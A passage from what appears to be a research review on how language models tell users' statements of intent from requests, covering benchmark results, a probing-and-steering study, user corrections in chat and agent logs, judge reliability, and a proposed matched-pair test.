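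With no special prompt, the assistant acted on the wrong reading in 42.5% of the Russian cases and 32.5% of the English ones. A prompt telling it not to guess cut these figures to 10.0% and 22.5%. The English improvement amounts to four conversations, and the author had developed the prompt from failures in Russian. The test counts unnecessary clarifying questions separately, so a model can't do well by asking about everything. The new prompt didn't increase such questions. Larger benchmarks could copy this separate count.

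*Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 model configurations on 1,000 videos of people talking near an assistant. A model could reply or output a marker for silence. For each video that called for a reply, another model separately checked whether the reply was in the user's language, whether it addressed the right request in a suitable form, and whether its content fitted the scene. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had the best overall score, passed 74.4% of the checks on intent but only 42.6% of those on content.

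That gap isn't evidence of response failure, because a model that correctly gives advice about a painting but overlooks the teacher's instruction to keep the board tilted has given the right kind of reply, only badly. The intent check comes closer to measuring force, meaning whether the model took the message as a statement or a request, but it uses only the reply, so a failure could still come from either cause.

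The contrastive pairs are more informative. Each pair puts the same request in two versions of a scene that differ in one condition, which changes the right response. In one pair, the user wants a warning if water spills from a saucer, and the water spills in only one version. The five best configurations passed both halves of a pair 19.5% of the time, close to the 19.0% expected if success on one half were unrelated to success on the other. Models that pass one half therefore seem no more likely to pass the other, although a reply could fail because it got a detail wrong as well as because the model misread the user's intent.

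In 47 of the pairs, one version calls for a reply and the other for silence. When the user had withdrawn the request in one version, the five best configurations wrongly made the same decision for both versions in only 8.4% of cases. When people in one version were talking to each other rather than to the assistant, the rate was 71.1%. The models varied a lot on the 18 pairs of this second kind. Gemini 3.5 Flash made the same decision for both versions in 16 of them and Gemini 4 Argon in 5, even though their overall scores were almost equal. Xin and colleagues could find this difference only because they scored pairs, since a model that always replies gets half of these videos right but none of the pairs.

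### Comparing what a model encodes with what it does

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) combined matched messages with an examination of the model's internals, which comes close to the double measurement needed to identify response failure. In each pair, both senders share something they made and end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Before that, one sender mentions being proud of it, while the other asks for blunt criticism. The first sender wants recognition, so giving that sender unrequested feedback counts as an error.

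Kwon tested six open models from four families, with up to 14 billion parameters, in three steps:

1. Kwon recorded each model's internal activations just before it began to reply, and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of message apart. The probe was right every time in all six models, even on phrasings it hadn't seen. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.
2. The models then replied normally. Three of them held back feedback from people who wanted recognition only 57% to 65% of the time. The other three managed 82% to 93%.
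3. Kwon steered the models that failed, by adding a pattern related to the probe to their activations while they wrote. They now held back feedback 85% to 98% of the time.

In those three models, information about what the sender wanted was present but often didn't affect the reply. This is the most direct evidence of response failure for unrequested help. Kwon trained the probe on correct answers, so its success shows that the information is available, but not that the model would describe the sender's wish correctly if asked. The steering makes it more likely that the information matters, though at full strength it could also suppress criticism that a user had explicitly requested.

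The wish was also fairly explicit in these messages. When Kwon replaced it with a hint, such as saying that the object was a birthday present for the sender's mother or was going into a portfolio, the probe's accuracy fell to between 87% and 95%. The models also gave less unwanted feedback in this version. The models are small, too. A 32-billion-parameter model withheld feedback 78% of the time without steering, but only the companies that build the leading closed models can repeat the experiment on them, because it requires access to the models' activations.

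### "No, I meant": corrections in chat logs

The tests so far rely on a researcher's or rater's idea of what the user wanted, whereas a correction comes from the user, who knows. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) explains how such corrections arise, in a sequence the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff called third-position repair. One person says something, the other's response shows how they understood it, and the first person can then correct any misunderstanding.

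*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) has a category for messages that correct the model in undergraduates' chats. One student wrote "no i mean without using boolean", and another wanted to "keep the whole essay" and cut about 300 words. In the published examples, students correct the topic, the method or the extent of the work, but none complains that they wanted no help. Searching logs for "no, I meant" would therefore find many misunderstandings, but probably few in which the model mistook a statement of intent for a request.

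Corrections are also hard to identify reliably. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations independently, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a turn contained feedback and 0.60 on what kind. GPT-4o-mini, given the same task, found only 35.9% of the feedback, and 61.1% of the turns it flagged were correct. A count made this way would come to about 59% of the true number, even with the wrongly flagged turns included.

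Their definition of feedback is also broad. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative feedback, although the model may have understood the original request and the user thought of the labels later.

Misreadings are easier to detect in sessions with coding agents. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer pushed back. A second pass removed almost half of the results, partly because the model had flagged behaviour it considered inappropriate when the developer hadn't objected. Of the 16,118 episodes left, 26.95% involved a misreading of what the developer wanted, or about one for every five sessions. But these were mostly wrong guesses about details. One agent, for example, read "pagination" as endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. The agent was right that the developer wanted a change, so the 27% doesn't measure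 how often agents mistake a question for an instruction.

Tang and colleagues deliberately left out cases in which a developer silently rejected the work or fixed it by hand. In chat, leaving out silent cases would distort the comparison between errors, because users leave a record when they ask again after a missed request but not when they skip unwanted advice. Counting corrections therefore probably understates unrequested help more than missed requests.

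*SWE-Together* (2026) replays coding sessions with a simulated user and gives full weight to explicit corrections but less to nudges, such as a sceptical question. This makes sense if a nudge is weaker evidence of a misreading, but the score then depends on the weights chosen.

User corrections can also reveal errors that automatic judges miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise replies that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once without it. For cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. Gemini chose the fixed revision in 34% of cases when a larger model wrote the revisions and 54% when a smaller one did.

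These two figures are uncertain because the automatic check for whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with a human's judgement (a kappa of 0.24). In a version where the researchers planted the errors, that kappa was 0.81, and the judge chose the corrected reply 54.6% and 80.9% of the time. An automatic judge given only a message and two polished replies can thus easily choose the one that misses what the user wanted, which is a problem for any test of free replies that relies on such a judge without specifying the user's intent.

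### A matched-pair test for "I want to" and "I want you to"

None of these studies isolates want-statements or compares "I want to" with "I want you to". The following design is an illustration, and nobody has run it.

A researcher can build a test from 100 tasks that the user and the model could each do alone, such as rewriting a chapter. Each task has a pair of conversations in which the user has already pasted in the text and asked for a word count, so the model has what it needs. The next message is "I want to rewrite this chapter tonight" in one and "I want you to rewrite this chapter tonight" in the other. Twenty people read each conversation and choose between "do it", "advise me", "hear my plan" and "can't tell". The main test includes only pairs for which at least 16 of them choose "hear my plan" for the first wording and "do it" for the second. The researcher reports the other pairs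 separately.

The model labels each message in one conversation and replies to it in a fresh one, so that the question about labels can't influence the reply. The replies score as follows:

| Reply | "I want to" | "I want you to" |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the chapter | 0 | 1 |
| Gives advice on rewriting | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledges the plan, with or without a one-line offer of help | 1 | 0 |
| Asks for a detail it needs to do the rewriting | 0 | 1 |
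| Only asks whether it should do the rewriting | ½ | 0 |

A pair passes only if both replies get a full point. A model that always rewrites the chapter would answer half of the messages correctly but pass no pairs. A model that chose at random between rewriting and wishing the user luck would pass about 25 of the 100 pairs.

The labels help explain the failures. Suppose all 100 pairs qualify, and the model labels 90 of the "I want to" messages as plans and 10 as requests. It gives unwanted help in reply to 40 of the 90 and all of the 10. Of these 50 bad replies, 40 would point to response failure and 10 to recognition failure, so more training on labelled announcements would fix at most a fifth of them.

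A model could pass the test by looking for the word "you", so the test also needs exceptions to that pattern. A user who writes "I want you to know I'm rewriting this chapter tonight" wants at most an acknowledgement. "I want to book a table for four" is a request when sent to a restaurant's assistant, even without the word "you". A model that handles the main pairs but fails these has learned a rule about wording.

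### When the right answer is unclear

Disagreement among human raters limits what any score can show. If raters split 43% to 57% on a message, a model that gives the less popular answer may read it as well as one that gives the more popular, "correct" answer. Hota and Jokinen also compared the scores each model gave the three classes with how people's votes split. GPT-4 followed these splits more closely than GPT-4o in every class, although it matched the most common label less often. Which model understood the messages better depends on whether a good reader should pick the most likely meaning or recognize that people would disagree.

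Raters may find replies easier to judge than messages. Kwon and two other people marked whether 60 replies contained unrequested feedback, and their pairwise kappas were between 0.70 and 0.88. These are much higher than the 0.414 for labelling messages, but the comparison is rough because Kwon's raters had only two options and the messages made the sender's wish fairly clear.

Even so, scorers give very different results for a reply that acknowledges the message and then offers help, such as "Congratulations on finishing it! I'm happy to give feedback if you'd like." Kwon's main scorer, which looks for words that offer feedback, would fail it. Kwon's second scorer, which compares the meaning of sentences, tended to pass warm replies even when they contained tips. Ariel and Laban's rule for empathy would pass this one too, since problem-solving makes up much less than half of it. The counts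 of grounding acts in simulated conversations would not include it as an acknowledgement, because it also does something else.

Under the example scoring rule above, such a reply passes because a user can easily ignore a one-line offer. A user who has asked three times not to get offers would disagree. Researchers could avoid settling this by reporting separately how often a model only acknowledges the statement, how often it adds an offer, and how often it goes ahead and helps.

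A judge's criteria for a right answer may also be too narrow. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user says "Hey, agent, mute that sound" while a phone chimes. Seed 2.0 Lite answered that the user wanted to mute his phone's notification sound. The automatic judge still marked one of three key facts as missing because the answer didn't mention the hand holding the phone at the bottom of the picture.

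A judge can also be too generous. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a model that was asked "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" According to the reference answer, the user wanted to know who played the girl in the 2003 film. The model explained that the two children have no names, and made clear that it had taken the question to be about their names. The judge marked this correct, although it was wrong by the reference. Still, a real user would have seen immediately what the model had assumed and could have corrected it in one short message.
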